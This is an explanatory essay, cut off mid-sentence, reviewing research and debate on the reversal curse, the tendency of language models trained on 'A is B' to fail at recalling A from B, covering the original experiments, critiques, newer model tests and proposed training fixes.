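# What the Reversal Curse Shows About Language Models

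## What is the reversal curse, and how strong is the evidence for it?

The reversal curse is a failure of recall in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model that has learned "A is B" from its training text often cannot produce A when asked about B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named the effect in *The Reversal Curse* (September 2023). In their opening example, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. Two other groups reported much the same thing in August and September of that year. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2026) still treats it as a basic failure of generalization.

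### How a model comes to hold a fact

The models in question are autoregressive, meaning that they predict each piece of text from the text before it. During training, a model goes through an enormous body of writing from left to right, giving a probability to every possible next piece at each point. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the piece that actually came next a little more likely in that position. Facts end up in the weights because storing them there makes sentences about them easier to predict, rather than because anyone enters them directly.

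Take a sentence that Berglund's team made up, "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and write n for the name and d for the description. The quantity that training tries to reduce on this sentence, called the loss, is roughly

loss = −log P(n) − log P(d | n)

where P(d | n) is the probability that the model gives to the description once it has read the name. So training makes the name likelier at the start of a text, and the description likelier after the name. The sum contains no term for P(n | d), the probability of the name once the model has read the description, and that is the one that matters for the question "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" It might still rise as a side effect.

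The reversal curse is the finding that a language model trained on "n is d", where n is a name and d is a description, doesn't learn to produce the name from the description. In the formal definition of Berglund and colleagues, the model suffers from the curse if P(n | d) is no higher than P(n′ | d), where n′ is a name picked at random. This is a stricter condition than giving a wrong answer. A model could in principle answer wrongly while still giving the correct name slightly better odds than a random name, and such a model would not meet the definition.

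Most training is pretraining, on text from the internet at large. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, changing the same weights. A model can also use a fact without being trained on it if the fact is in context, meaning in the text the model is processing when it answers. Ted Sanders of OpenAI (2023) compared this to taking an exam with open notes, and advised against using fine-tuning to teach a model new knowledge. The reversal curse concerns facts in the weights, since GPT-3 could reverse almost every one of the team's invented facts when the sentence stating it was in context.

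### Invented people and invented instructions

A fair test needs facts that are not in the model's existing training data in either order, so the researchers had GPT-4 invent some. Each fact joined a fictitious name to a description meant to fit only one person. Thirty facts went into the training set with the name first and thirty with the description first. Every fact appeared in thirty paraphrases that kept its order, because earlier work had found that models generalize better from a fact worded in many ways. Another thirty facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents. The researchers did not test the model on these, but included them so that it could learn that people state such facts in both orders.

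They then fine-tuned GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model whose largest version has 175 billion weights, and tested it on each fact with ten prompts it had not seen. Forward questions follow the order of the training sentence, and reverse questions go against it. The largest version scored as follows.

| Order in the training text | Forward questions | Reverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
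| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because only exact matches counted, and a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. Strict scoring doesn't explain the low reverse scores. Guessing at random among the thirty correct names would have scored about 3%.

A model that never gives the right name could still assign it a slightly higher probability than a wrong one, so the team also compared log-probabilities, which are negative and closer to zero for more likely names. In one run of the largest model, the correct name averaged −10.47 after its description and a random wrong name averaged −10.28. If these are natural logarithms, that is about 1 chance in 35,000 against 1 in 29,000. (A probability of 90% would be about −0.1.) The team repeated the comparison on four model sizes, with three training runs each, and found no significant difference in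 any of the twelve runs. In eleven of them, the correct name was less likely than the random one. So although thirty facts is a small sample, the results don't look like a weak preference for the correct name that the tests failed to detect.

To test whether other settings would work, the team tried twenty combinations of learning rate and batch size on the smallest GPT-3, ran a similar search on Llama-1, a model family from Meta, and in one run enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents. Reverse accuracy stayed at or near zero. Sanders's warning about fine-tuning has some merit here, but it cannot explain the pattern by itself. The facts did get into the weights, because otherwise the forward scores would have been near zero too.

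Another of the paper's experiments used instructions instead of facts. The researchers wrote 1,100 question-and-answer pairs as instructions to the model. One dataset put the question first ("Answer this question with that answer") and the other put the answer first ("Answer with this when you see that question"). For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, so that the model could learn from examples how to follow the instructions. On the remaining 100, Llama-1 models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time after training on question-first instructions and less than 7% of the time after training on answer-first ones. The authors attribute the lower figure to chance, because the answers are related in meaning to their questions and a model that merely repeats a fitting answer from its training will sometimes be right. The experiment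 is useful because the two datasets have the same content. The answer-first dataset also included 1,000 pairs in both orders, but this did not help the model with the other 100.

### Real celebrities

The Tom Cruise example comes from an experiment on real people, the best-known and weakest part of the paper. The researchers took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It succeeded 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave GPT-4 the parent from each pair and asked for a child, and it named the celebrity 33% of the time.

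The 79% and 33% aren't directly comparable because they have different denominators. The first is a share of all the questions about parents. The second is a share of the 1,573 pairs that GPT-4 had already got right, so its forward score on those is 100% by construction. Any pairs that GPT-4 knew only from parent to child were left out. The scoring behind the 33% was also lenient. The team asked each question ten times and counted a success if the celebrity came up at least once, because a sibling of the celebrity is also a correct answer when the model is asked to name a child of the parent. Elsewhere the paper gives GPT-4's score as 28%, perhaps because that figure is an average over the ten tries, as the one for GPT-3.5 is.

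Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative, mainly because they could not check what GPT-4 was trained on. They guess that web pages rarely name the parent before the celebrity, in which case the curse would explain the gap. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, so the team tested Llama-1 models without such training. These too were much better at naming the parent than the child. Wording is another problem. In the forum post announcing the paper, Berglund and colleagues noted that GPT-4 could sometimes identify Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son when given a different prompt. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that Cruise's mother goes by more than one name, and one of the authors agreed that it was a poor choice of example.

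The celebrity result is still useful because it shows the lopsided recall one would expect if the curse affects models in ordinary use. But it doesn't test the formal definition, because the team did not compare the right child with a random one. The other evidence for the curse is strong enough without it.

### Does it happen in pretraining?

Models acquire most of what they know during pretraining, not through later fine-tuning on a few thousand short documents. Pretraining uses far more text, with far more variety, and may leave facts in a more flexible form.

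Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictitious people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave their birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. For half of the people, they also trained the models on reverse questions with answers, such as who was born on a certain date in a certain city. They then asked the models the same kinds of question about the other half.

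Accuracy was close to zero, even when the question listed all six attributes and the models had to give only a first name. It stayed there when each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled, and with models up to 5.5 times larger and fifty times as much data. The only change that helped was rewriting the biographies so that some of the attributes came before the name. This matters for interpreting the near-zero accuracy because it shows that the models could handle the questions and answer with names. They also had examples of reversal for 50,000 people to learn from, whereas Berglund's team had supplied thirty facts in both orders.

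Such an experiment cannot show how often the problem arises with real text, which does not always put the name first. Allen-Zhu and Li write that language models cannot do this kind of search, "period", but their results support only the narrower claim that models cannot do it for facts that the training text gives in just one order. They also tested GPT-4 on real text. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. They present this only as an illustration, because nobody can tell which questions a model trained on the internet has already seen.

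Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used a different method to study pretraining in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. An influence function estimates how much a model's probability for some output would change if a given text were added to its training data. It requires no retraining, so the group could apply it to language models of up to 52 billion weights. They took the invented statement "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" and estimated how much various training sentences would help a model complete it with the name. Rewordings that kept the name at the end had high influence. Sentences that began with the name had much less, and their influence did not change when the researchers deleted the words about the presidency, so it came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" and not from what the sentence stated about him.

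The same held for translation. For an English-to-Mandarin query, the most influential texts mostly had the English first. In one example, putting the Mandarin first cut the influence score from 0.116 to 0.030, not far above the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. Grosse and colleagues suggest this happens because a model starts processing the words it has already read in its lower layers and works out the details of its prediction in the upper ones. A name at the start of a sentence therefore involves different weights from the same name at the end, and updating one set leaves the other unchanged.

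This extends the finding beyond small synthetic models and beyond statements of fact, but the evidence is indirect. The method estimates the effect of small changes to a trained model's weights, and the paper notes that models might still learn to generalize across word order through processes the method does not capture. It also depends on a series of approximations, and outsiders cannot rerun it because the models are private. Allen-Zhu and Li did not rely on such estimates, since they trained models and measured their answers. The two studies have different weaknesses, but their results agree.

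### The dispute over training format

The most direct challenge came from the writer Andrew Mayne. In *Is the Reversal Curse Real?* (November 2023), he blamed the format of the training data. Berglund's team had split each document into a "prompt" and a "completion" for OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whereas Mayne kept each statement whole. He fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about a book that Tom Cruise never wrote, and reported that the model could then identify Cruise from the book.

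The format could matter if the service computed the loss on the completion alone. For a name-first fact, the model would then be trained to predict the description but never the name. One of the authors replied in the forum discussion that they had trained on both the prompt and the completion, and the paper's appendix confirms this. Daniel Paleka, a researcher who had first attributed Mayne's result to which tokens the loss covered, withdrew that explanation and wrote that he no longer saw how the two formats differed.

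The loss formula supports the same conclusion. Including the prompt adds the term for P(n), which makes the name likelier in general but does not tie it to the description. The authors made a similar point in the second half of their reply, saying that Mayne had used a single name, so his training may just have made "Tom Cruise" a likelier answer to anything. To rule that out, one has to ask the model about something unrelated to Cruise and see whether his name comes up just as readily.

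Berglund and colleagues ran a check of this sort on Daphne Barrington. They trained Llama-1 on thirty wordings of one fact about her, then measured how well the model predicted her name after her own description and after other people's. It predicted her name equally well in both cases. The check doesn't exactly match Mayne's test because it used prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts a set of numbers placed before the input. But the main experiment has the same safeguard, because it compares the correct name with other names from the same training set.

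Mayne's result may still reflect a real effect. Paleka reports that it held for Tom Cruise but not for Uriah Hawthorne, one of the invented names, and a model may learn new facts differently when they concern a name that appeared many thousands of times in its training data. Testing this would require a range of famous names and invented books, with mismatched pairs for comparison. Paleka also raised the more general worry that OpenAI can change how its fine-tuning service works without telling anyone. This applies to the GPT-3 experiments as much as to Mayne's, but not to those on Llama-1 or on the models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained themselves.

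## Does it show that language models cannot do basic logic?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, thought that it did. In his newsletter soon after the paper appeared, he called the reversal curse "a clear, sharp failure in reasoning". His argument has four steps, and his critics dispute different ones.

1. If A is B, then B is A. Few inferences are more elementary.
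2. The training data of a large model must contain billions of examples of symmetrical relationships.
3. A model trained on all of this still fails to get from "A is B" to "B is A".
4. So networks of this kind do not learn universal rules from examples, because they lack explicit variables.

A variable here means what it does in algebra. The rule "if x = y, then y = x" holds whatever x and y stand for, so a program that contains it can apply it to names it has never processed. In his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus argued that the usual neural networks contain no such rules and so do poorly outside the range of their training examples. For example, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers using only even numbers, which end in 0. When given an odd number, it still put 0 at the end, because nothing in training had required a 1 there. The reversal curse is fairly similar, since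 nothing in the sentence about Daphne Barrington requires a model to produce her name after her description. Marcus still holds this view, and in *LLMs don’t do formal reasoning* he calls combining neural networks with symbolic machinery "likely a necessary condition for going forward".

Marcus traces the point further back, to a 1988 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They argued that thought is systematic: anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, because the two thoughts have the same parts in different places. They said that neural networks gave no reason to expect this. Marcus believes that they directly anticipated the curse, but their argument is only loosely related to it. That John loves the girl does not imply that she loves him. Fodor and Pylyshyn were concerned with which thoughts a mind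 can have, whereas the curse is about whether a model that has learned a fact in one direction can retrieve it in the other. GPT-3 learned name-first and description-first sentences in the same training run, so it could evidently handle both.

Language Log, a linguistics blog, similarly called the paper "one of the clearest of many recent arguments" for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. Its weaker claim, that the result is at least evidence against the idea that ever-larger language models will solve all problems, is much easier to defend.

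Some researchers still treat the reversal curse as a failure of logic. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) discuss it first in the section on logic and call it "fundamental", by which they mean that it comes from a model's architecture and appears across many tasks. In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus recommended the survey to anyone who wants to know how far the field still has to go, though he did not mention the curse.

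The survey also contains a problem for step 4. Song and colleagues note that the curse does not affect BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. BERT has no more explicit variables than GPT-3 does, so the lack of them is not enough to produce the curse. Marcus could answer that BERT has not learned a universal rule either, and some evidence supports this. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models which pass reversal tests after this kind of training seem to store the two directions as separate entries. If so, the curse is a poor test of whether a model has learned the rule, since a model can avoid the curse without learning it.

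### The same facts in the prompt

Step 3 is true only of facts learned in training. Berglund and colleagues also put their invented facts into GPT-3's prompt, after three worked examples of the task, and asked for each one in the other order. Three of the four model sizes got every fact right in both directions. The smallest got every name-first fact right and missed one in thirty of the description-first ones.

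This test is very easy, however, because apart from worked examples, the prompt contains only one name and one description. A model could score 100% by copying whichever of them the question leaves out. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made the test harder by putting the whole dataset into the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, so that it had to pick out the right person among many. They then compared the probability of the correct name with those of three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. The model scored nearly 100% with the dataset in the prompt, but near zero after fine-tuning on the same dataset.

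A score that far below chance means that the model had learned something that misled it. According to Lampinen and colleagues, the fine-tuned model always preferred names that it had been trained to predict, whatever description came before them. It had learned which names tend to follow descriptions, and that would lead to wrong answers here whether or not the model was good at logic.

The group found the same gap with syllogisms. They wrote 69 using made-up words, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." Fine-tuning on these brought the model somewhat above chance at choosing the right conclusion, and putting them in the prompt worked much better. The group also had a language model write out what follows from each training sentence, including reversals, and added the results to the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on Berglund's reverse questions then rose to about the level reached in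 context. The language model had supplied the missing inferences from the original sentences alone, which would be hard to explain if such models could not make them.

One result from Lampinen and colleagues favours Marcus. Accuracy in context dropped substantially when they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, whereas a rule stated over variables should work equally well for any name. They suspect that the model has trouble finding information in a long text full of unfamiliar words. If so, it would be failing to locate the premise rather than failing to reverse it, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these two failures.

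There is now far stronger evidence for deduction in written text than reversed sentences. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A model working on such a proof can write out the premises it needs, so the proof is evidence about reasoning in context, and we learn little from it about facts that are only in the weights.

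Marcus knew about the in-context results in 2023, because Owain Evans, who led the research on the curse, had sent him examples. He attributed the successes to "matching a template" and objected that an abstraction a model has in one context should carry over to another. He wrote that users shouldn't have to ask in a special way to get the answer they need. The remark about templates has not held up well. The rest of his complaint is fair but narrower than his original one, because in making it he grants that a model can reverse a statement in its prompt and objects only that the ability does not extend to facts in the weights.

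*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that models can reverse a trained fact even when the prompt does not state it, if they get a multiple-choice question that shows both A and B. This works at least when the training text put the name first. Because the question supplies the name, the model only has to recognise the answer. Lampinen and colleagues did not show their model the options, which may be part of the reason it did so badly.

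### What the original paper claimed

Marcus and Language Log were both responding to the paper's first version, whose abstract encouraged their reading by stating that models "exhibit a basic failure of logical deduction". Berglund and colleagues kept the phrase in the version they presented at a workshop later in 2023. In the final abstract, for a 2024 conference, they dropped it and added that models can deduce the reverse if "A is B" appears in context.

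The authors had not changed their minds as much as this suggests. They had already said in the first version's introduction that GPT-4 could reverse a statement in its prompt "perfectly well", and that relating the curse to logical deduction was a simplification. One difficulty is that nobody can test directly whether a model has deduced "B is A" from its training. A model learns to predict what people would write, which may not be true, so it might have made the deduction and still not give the answer.

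Berglund and colleagues preferred to call the curse a failure of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. People often vary the order of a sentence, so a body of text that contains "n is d" is more likely to contain "d is n" as well. A model that had learned this pattern would raise the probability of the reversed sentence after training on the original, for statistical reasons and without any notion of identity or symmetry. This is a better description of what the experiments measured, because the formal definition of the curse is also about probabilities.

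### Can "A is B" always be reversed?

Several readers rejected step 1. In the discussion under the forum post by Berglund and colleagues, one pointed out that "the apple is red" does not imply "red is the apple", and that English probably uses "is" for other purposes more often than for identity. Commenters at Language Log gave the example "Socrates is a man", where "is" marks membership of a group. They also objected to the paper's leading example, "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany", which is only true if the count begins with the Federal Republic in 1949. If it begins with German unification in 1871, the ninth chancellor was Friedrich Ebert. One commenter concluded that a model's failure to reverse such sentences could be seen as "proper caution".

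The invented facts avoid most of this problem because their descriptions are unique. "The director of 'A Journey Through Time'" also begins with a definite article, which usually signals identity. More importantly, caution can explain why a model doesn't commit to an answer, but not why GPT-3 gave the right name no better odds than a random one. A model that was merely unsure whether the sentence could be reversed should still have given the right name better odds. One author added in the discussion that some association from B back to A would be useful even for relations that do not reverse. If A is B's mother, for example, sentences such as "B knows A" become more likely.

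The results in context are also evidence against the caution theory. If GPT-3 failed to reverse statements because it treated "is" as membership, or as ambiguous, it should have failed in context too.

The reader who had brought up the apple then made a subtler argument, that people have no general rule for reversing "A is B". Instead, they have thousands of specific patterns, such as "this person is the composer of that work", and need some knowledge of what composers are to apply them. On this view, a model that fails to reverse such sentences lacks detailed knowledge rather than basic logic. This may well be right about people, but it doesn't explain the curse, because GPT-3 had the knowledge it needed to reverse the sentences in its prompt.

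The problem also isn't limited to the word "is". Lampinen and colleagues tested comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", from which it follows that glon are less dangerous than femp. Here too the model did better with the statements in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them, though by a smaller margin. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) frame the problem in what seems a sensible way. They use "A is B" as shorthand for a fact relating A and B, and ask only whether a model can answer a reverse question whose answer follows from that fact.

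### Is logic the right standard?

Gwern Branwen, who writes about machine learning, made a more radical objection in the same forum discussion. Branwen argued that if a system falls short of some ideal but does its job just as well, this may discredit the ideal rather than the system. AI programs built on formal logic, such as Cyc, a decades-long attempt to write down common sense as explicit statements and rules, had scaled badly and handled real-world ambiguity poorly. If logic were so useful, Branwen wrote, people would be using those programs instead of language models.

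Branwen then questioned how much the curse matters in practice. Hardly anyone wants to know who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, and if people did, they would write about it in that order and models would learn the answer from their text. Storing facts in both directions would be harder for a network, which would also have to learn which relations can be reversed. For example, if A is the mother of B, B is almost certainly not the mother of A. One-way storage might therefore be sensible. Branwen acknowledged that the curse could start to matter once models had learned everything easier, and suggested testing this by training models of increasing size on data that includes reversed text to see whether they improve faster.

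Evans agreed with much of this, including the point that facts people care about tend to appear in both orders. He made an exception for new research, because a model doing scientific work could need a discovery that the training data may not cover well, either because it is recent or because people have missed its importance. He also thought logic was more useful in formal subjects than in the messy everyday ones Cyc was meant to cover, where long chains of deduction rarely help.

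Evans's case is realistic but fairly narrow. A scientist who knows that a finding is relevant can put it in the prompt, and the model can then reverse it. The problem remains for findings that nobody thought to supply, and a well-read assistant would be most useful for those. Branwen's argument is about whether the failure is important, and it gives no reason to doubt that a model trained on one order fails to generalize to the other.

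### Do people do any better?

Both Marcus and Berglund's team assume that people can easily reverse such facts. Many readers doubted this, and several mentioned the alphabet, which most people find much harder to say backwards.

Berglund and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and Lewandowsky (1995) in which changing the visual and spatial features of the study material affected how well people recalled it backwards but not forwards. This suggests that people use different processes for the two tasks. But reciting a list backwards means producing every item in a new order, while answering the reverse questions only requires giving one half of a pair when shown the other. A closer human equivalent is learning that "casa" means "house" and then translating in either direction.

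People are good at recalling learned pairs in both directions. Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz argued in 1962 that the association between two learned items is equally strong both ways, and that any apparent difference arises because one item is easier to bring to mind than the other. Equal scores alone would not prove this, since a person might have two separate associations that happen to be equally strong. In a 2002 study, the memory researcher Michael Kahana therefore tested people on the same word pairs in both directions. Those who could recall a pair one way could nearly always recall it the other way, almost as consistently as if they had taken the same test twice. GPT-3 almost never succeeded in the reverse direction, however well it did in the first.

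Asch and Ebenholtz's point about how easily an item comes to mind is also relevant to the celebrity questions. One reader of Berglund and colleagues predicted that people, unlike GPT-4, would do better at naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son than at naming Tom Cruise's mother, because many people can recognise an obscure name that they could never recall. Another expected people to have the same trouble as GPT-4, reasoning that they store the information under the celebrity. Asking each question to a different group of people would test these predictions, but nobody in the discussion had results from such an experiment.

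Evans guessed that people also learn in only one direction but make up for it by rehearsing, an idea he called "highly speculative". Someone learning Spanish repeats "casa, house, casa, house", which contains both orders. The experiments on word pairs don't rule this out, because participants who see both words together can rehearse them in the same way. If Evans is right, people overcome the problem much as Lampinen and colleagues overcame it for Gemini, by generating the missing order and learning from it. People and models would still differ, because ordinary training doesn't include this step. Berglund and colleagues know of no ordering effect in people as stark as the one they found in models.

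Marcus did not think human lapses were relevant. He would not want a calculator to be slower and less accurate at 999.252 × 13.1 than at 100 × 13 just because a person would be, and he expects computers to make the best use of the information they have. This is a reasonable standard for a product, but the comparison with people also shows how little backward recall reveals about reasoning. Someone who struggles to recite the alphabet backward may still be an excellent logician, and the way to find out is to give them premises and see what they conclude.

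## Do newer models still fail, and do they lack a model of the world?

If a model can reverse a statement in its prompt but not one from its training, the trouble must lie in how training stores facts. Training on "n is d" has no term for P(n | d), but an ideal reasoner could work out that probability from P(n) and P(d | n) with Bayes' rule:

P(n | d) = P(d | n) P(n) / Σ P(d | n′) P(n′)

where the sum runs over every possible name n′, including n. Suppose there are thirty equally likely names, and the description has a probability of 50% after the right one and 0.1% after each of the others. The right name then has a probability of about 95% given the description. (Strictly, this assumes that word order makes no difference, since "n is d" and "d is n" are different sentences.)

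So a model that does well on forward questions already has enough information in its weights to answer the reverse ones. To use it, the model would have to search through the names for the one that best predicts the description, and predicting the next word doesn't involve that search. Similarly, a phone book sorted by name contains the information needed to match a number to its owner, but you have to look through the entries one by one to find it.

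### Why the lookup runs one way

Soon after the paper appeared, Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of neural networks, described the fact about Tom Cruise's mother as an entry in a one-way lookup table. In Nanda's explanation, early layers of the network combine "Tom" with "Cruise", and a unit that responds to the combination makes "Mary" the likely next word, followed by "Lee" and "Pfeiffer". Recognising a name depends on the early layers and the input side of such units, while producing a name depends on their output side and on later layers. Training on the sentence strengthens the entry that leads from Cruise to Pfeiffer. An entry from Pfeiffer to Cruise would use different weights, which don't need to change for the model to predict that sentence.

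Nanda also explained why the problem disappears when both names are in the prompt. The model can then copy the name it needs from earlier in the text, so it doesn't need an entry in the table. He offered this as intuition, not as the result of an experiment on the curse. But his explanation fits the results of Grosse and colleagues, who suggested a similar one. It would also explain why larger models did no better, since a larger model gets no more training on the reverse entry than a smaller one.

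### Newer models on well-known facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, the newest of which were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The aim was to distinguish between facts missing from a model's weights and facts that are stored there but that the model fails to recall.

They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. To test whether a model had encoded this fact, they gave it the article up to where Paterson's name appears and had it either finish the sentence or answer a question about the bassist. They then removed the article and asked four questions. Two forward questions, worded differently, asked for what comes later in the article (here the bassist), and two reverse questions asked for what comes earlier (the band). A model counted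 as recalling the fact only if it answered all four correctly in more than half of eight tries. The table gives the results for some of the models. Its last column counts facts that a model recalled either with or without thinking, which is text it writes to work through a question before answering.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
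| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5% | 66.6% | 79.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |

The strongest models had encoded nearly all the facts, and many of their recall failures depended on the direction of the question. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions than on forward ones. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when asked forwards and 74% in reverse. Thinking added 12 points to the forward score and 19 to the reverse score, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Thinking didn't narrow the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash or the Gemma models.

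The comparison slightly favors forward questions, because they have the same answers as the test for encoding. But Calderon and colleagues found the same pattern when they included facts that the models had not encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same kind, such as people or places.

The gap here is only 9 points, whereas models score near zero on invented facts when asked in reverse. This is probably because facts on Wikipedia also appear in many other texts, often in the other order, so a model can learn the reverse direction from those. Since the order in one article is only a rough guide to the order in training, GPT-5's 74% shows that it can answer many questions that run against the order of one article, but not that it can reverse a fact it learned in only one order.

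The models also answered multiple-choice versions of the questions. In this format the reverse questions were no harder than the forward ones, and for nine of the models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and merely fail to recall it in one of them. This doesn't follow, because a one-way lookup table would produce the same result. If "Love and Money" is among the options, a model can go from the band to its bassist, which is the forward direction, and choose the option that fits.

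Their explanation of why thinking helps is more convincing. In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not otherwise recall, compared with 5–20% of those they had not encoded. If thinking worked mainly by deduction or educated guessing, it would probably help more with facts missing from the weights. No comparable results seem to exist yet for models released after GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

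### Newer models on newly trained facts

Testing whether a recent model can reverse a fact requires controlling what it learns. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on the invented people from the original experiments. Of the 120 names, 60 appeared only before their descriptions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model failed completely on reverse questions about these people, even with 16 attempts at each. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model that showed no weakness on reverse questions in the Wikipedia tests, so a good score on well-known facts is poor evidence that a model is free of the reversal curse.

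The researchers then trained Gemini to think about such questions. They first trained it on a few examples of the thinking they wanted, written by a more capable model. They then used 30 of the 60 names for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and kept the other 30 for testing.

In one successful case, the model was asked for the "record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken". It recalled what more than twenty other people were known for before it reached Dominic Mullins, whose description matched. Each step went forward from a name to a description, so the model never had to go directly from a description to a name. Checking names one at a time against the description is roughly what Bayes' rule requires.

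This only works if the model produces the right name, which the researchers made easier by also training it to generate random names from the list. It must then recall each description correctly, and it often doesn't. While searching for the free-diver, it credited the mystery series "Celestial Detective" to two different people and corrected neither statement. Accuracy on a single attempt remained low. More attempts helped, but the model still did much worse than when its prompt contained all the facts.

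Chaudhry and colleagues had more success when the model could also reach the answer through other facts. On syllogisms about invented categories, thinking raised the model's performance to about the level it reached when the facts were in its prompt. Thinking also helped with a separate set of facts on which the model had not practised thinking. Adding generated inferences to the training data, as Lampinen and colleagues had done, helped only with the facts that those inferences covered. In both sets, strict reversals, which can be answered only by inverting a single fact, were much harder than syllogisms.

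A list of 120 invented people is short enough to search, while a question about a real person could have millions of possible answers. But real questions usually contain clues that narrow those possibilities, which may partly explain why GPT-5 gained so much from thinking.

### Do training fixes produce one fact or two?

A more direct remedy is to train on reversed text as well, which adds the missing term to the loss. In the forum discussion of the original paper, one reader asked why nobody had tried this. Another replied that it would probably work but would sidestep the interesting question, because the model would learn both orders instead of inferring one from the other. In 2024, Golovneva and colleagues found that training on text in both directions did reduce the curse.

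Masked training, which Google used for BERT, has a similar effect without reversed text. If the training hides the words "Daphne Barrington", the model has to predict them from the description. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested masked training on BERT-Large, a version of BERT with 340 million weights, and on Gemma 3 4B. Gemma is autoregressive, so they gave it each sentence with some words hidden and trained it to predict the complete sentence that followed. Most of the facts appeared in both orders during training, but the ones they tested appeared in only one.

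BERT-Large answered 86.4% of the reverse questions about Berglund's invented people correctly, and Gemma answered 45.0%. On comparisons between made-up words, BERT-Large scored 60.2% and Gemma scored 16.7%. Gemma scored close to zero after ordinary training. The two models differ in size and design, so their scores don't show which kind of masking is better.

The researchers then repeated the training without ever hiding the name that the reverse question asks for, and accuracy fell to 0%. So access to the words on both sides is not enough. The model also needs practice at predicting a name from what follows it, as we would expect if the missing term is the problem.

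Coda-Forno and colleagues next examined whether a model that passes the test stores a fact once and uses it in both directions, or stores it separately for each direction. They recorded the model's internal activity just before it gave the forward answer and just before it gave the reverse one. For the same fact, the two patterns were far apart. This proves little by itself, since a model about to produce a name should be in a different state from one about to produce a film title, even if both answers come from the same stored fact.

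Their other test is more informative. If the model had a general way of turning a fact around, the difference between the forward and reverse patterns might look similar from one fact to the next. The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish these differences from those between one fact and another. It did no better than chance for Gemma when the second fact was unrelated, and it mostly failed for BERT-Large when the second fact was about the same person. This suggests that the models learn the reverse direction as an additional entry, but the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated link is still possible.

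Research on model editing, which changes individual facts in a trained model's weights, supports the same reading. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that an edit can change a model's forward answer without changing its reverse answer, which would be strange if both came from a single record. The paper also notes that reversal failures persist in models that use the text on both sides of the word they are predicting.

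### Tying the two directions together

Boshi Wang and Huan Sun propose a deeper cause in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* The binding problem is a long-standing question in neuroscience about how a brain or network combines information from different places into a single concept. Wang and Sun argue that a language model represents a person one way when it reads the name and another way when it is about to produce it, and fails to connect the two representations.

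To test this, they removed the names. They trained ordinary transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on invented facts in which each person or thing was a single symbol with its own adjustable vector. The training data gave every fact in both directions for some people and in only one direction for others, whose reversed facts served as the test. The models ranked the right answer at or near the top, with a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position, where 1 is perfect) between 0.81 and 0.98. When the researchers gave each person a two-word name instead, accuracy fell to 0.0%, regardless of the network's depth.

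So the architecture doesn't rule out reversal, and the difficulty comes from having to read and produce names. Wang and Sun believe that similar names make it worse. Let a and b be the network's internal vectors for two people, and α and β the activity of the units that produce these vectors. One step of training changes a by approximately

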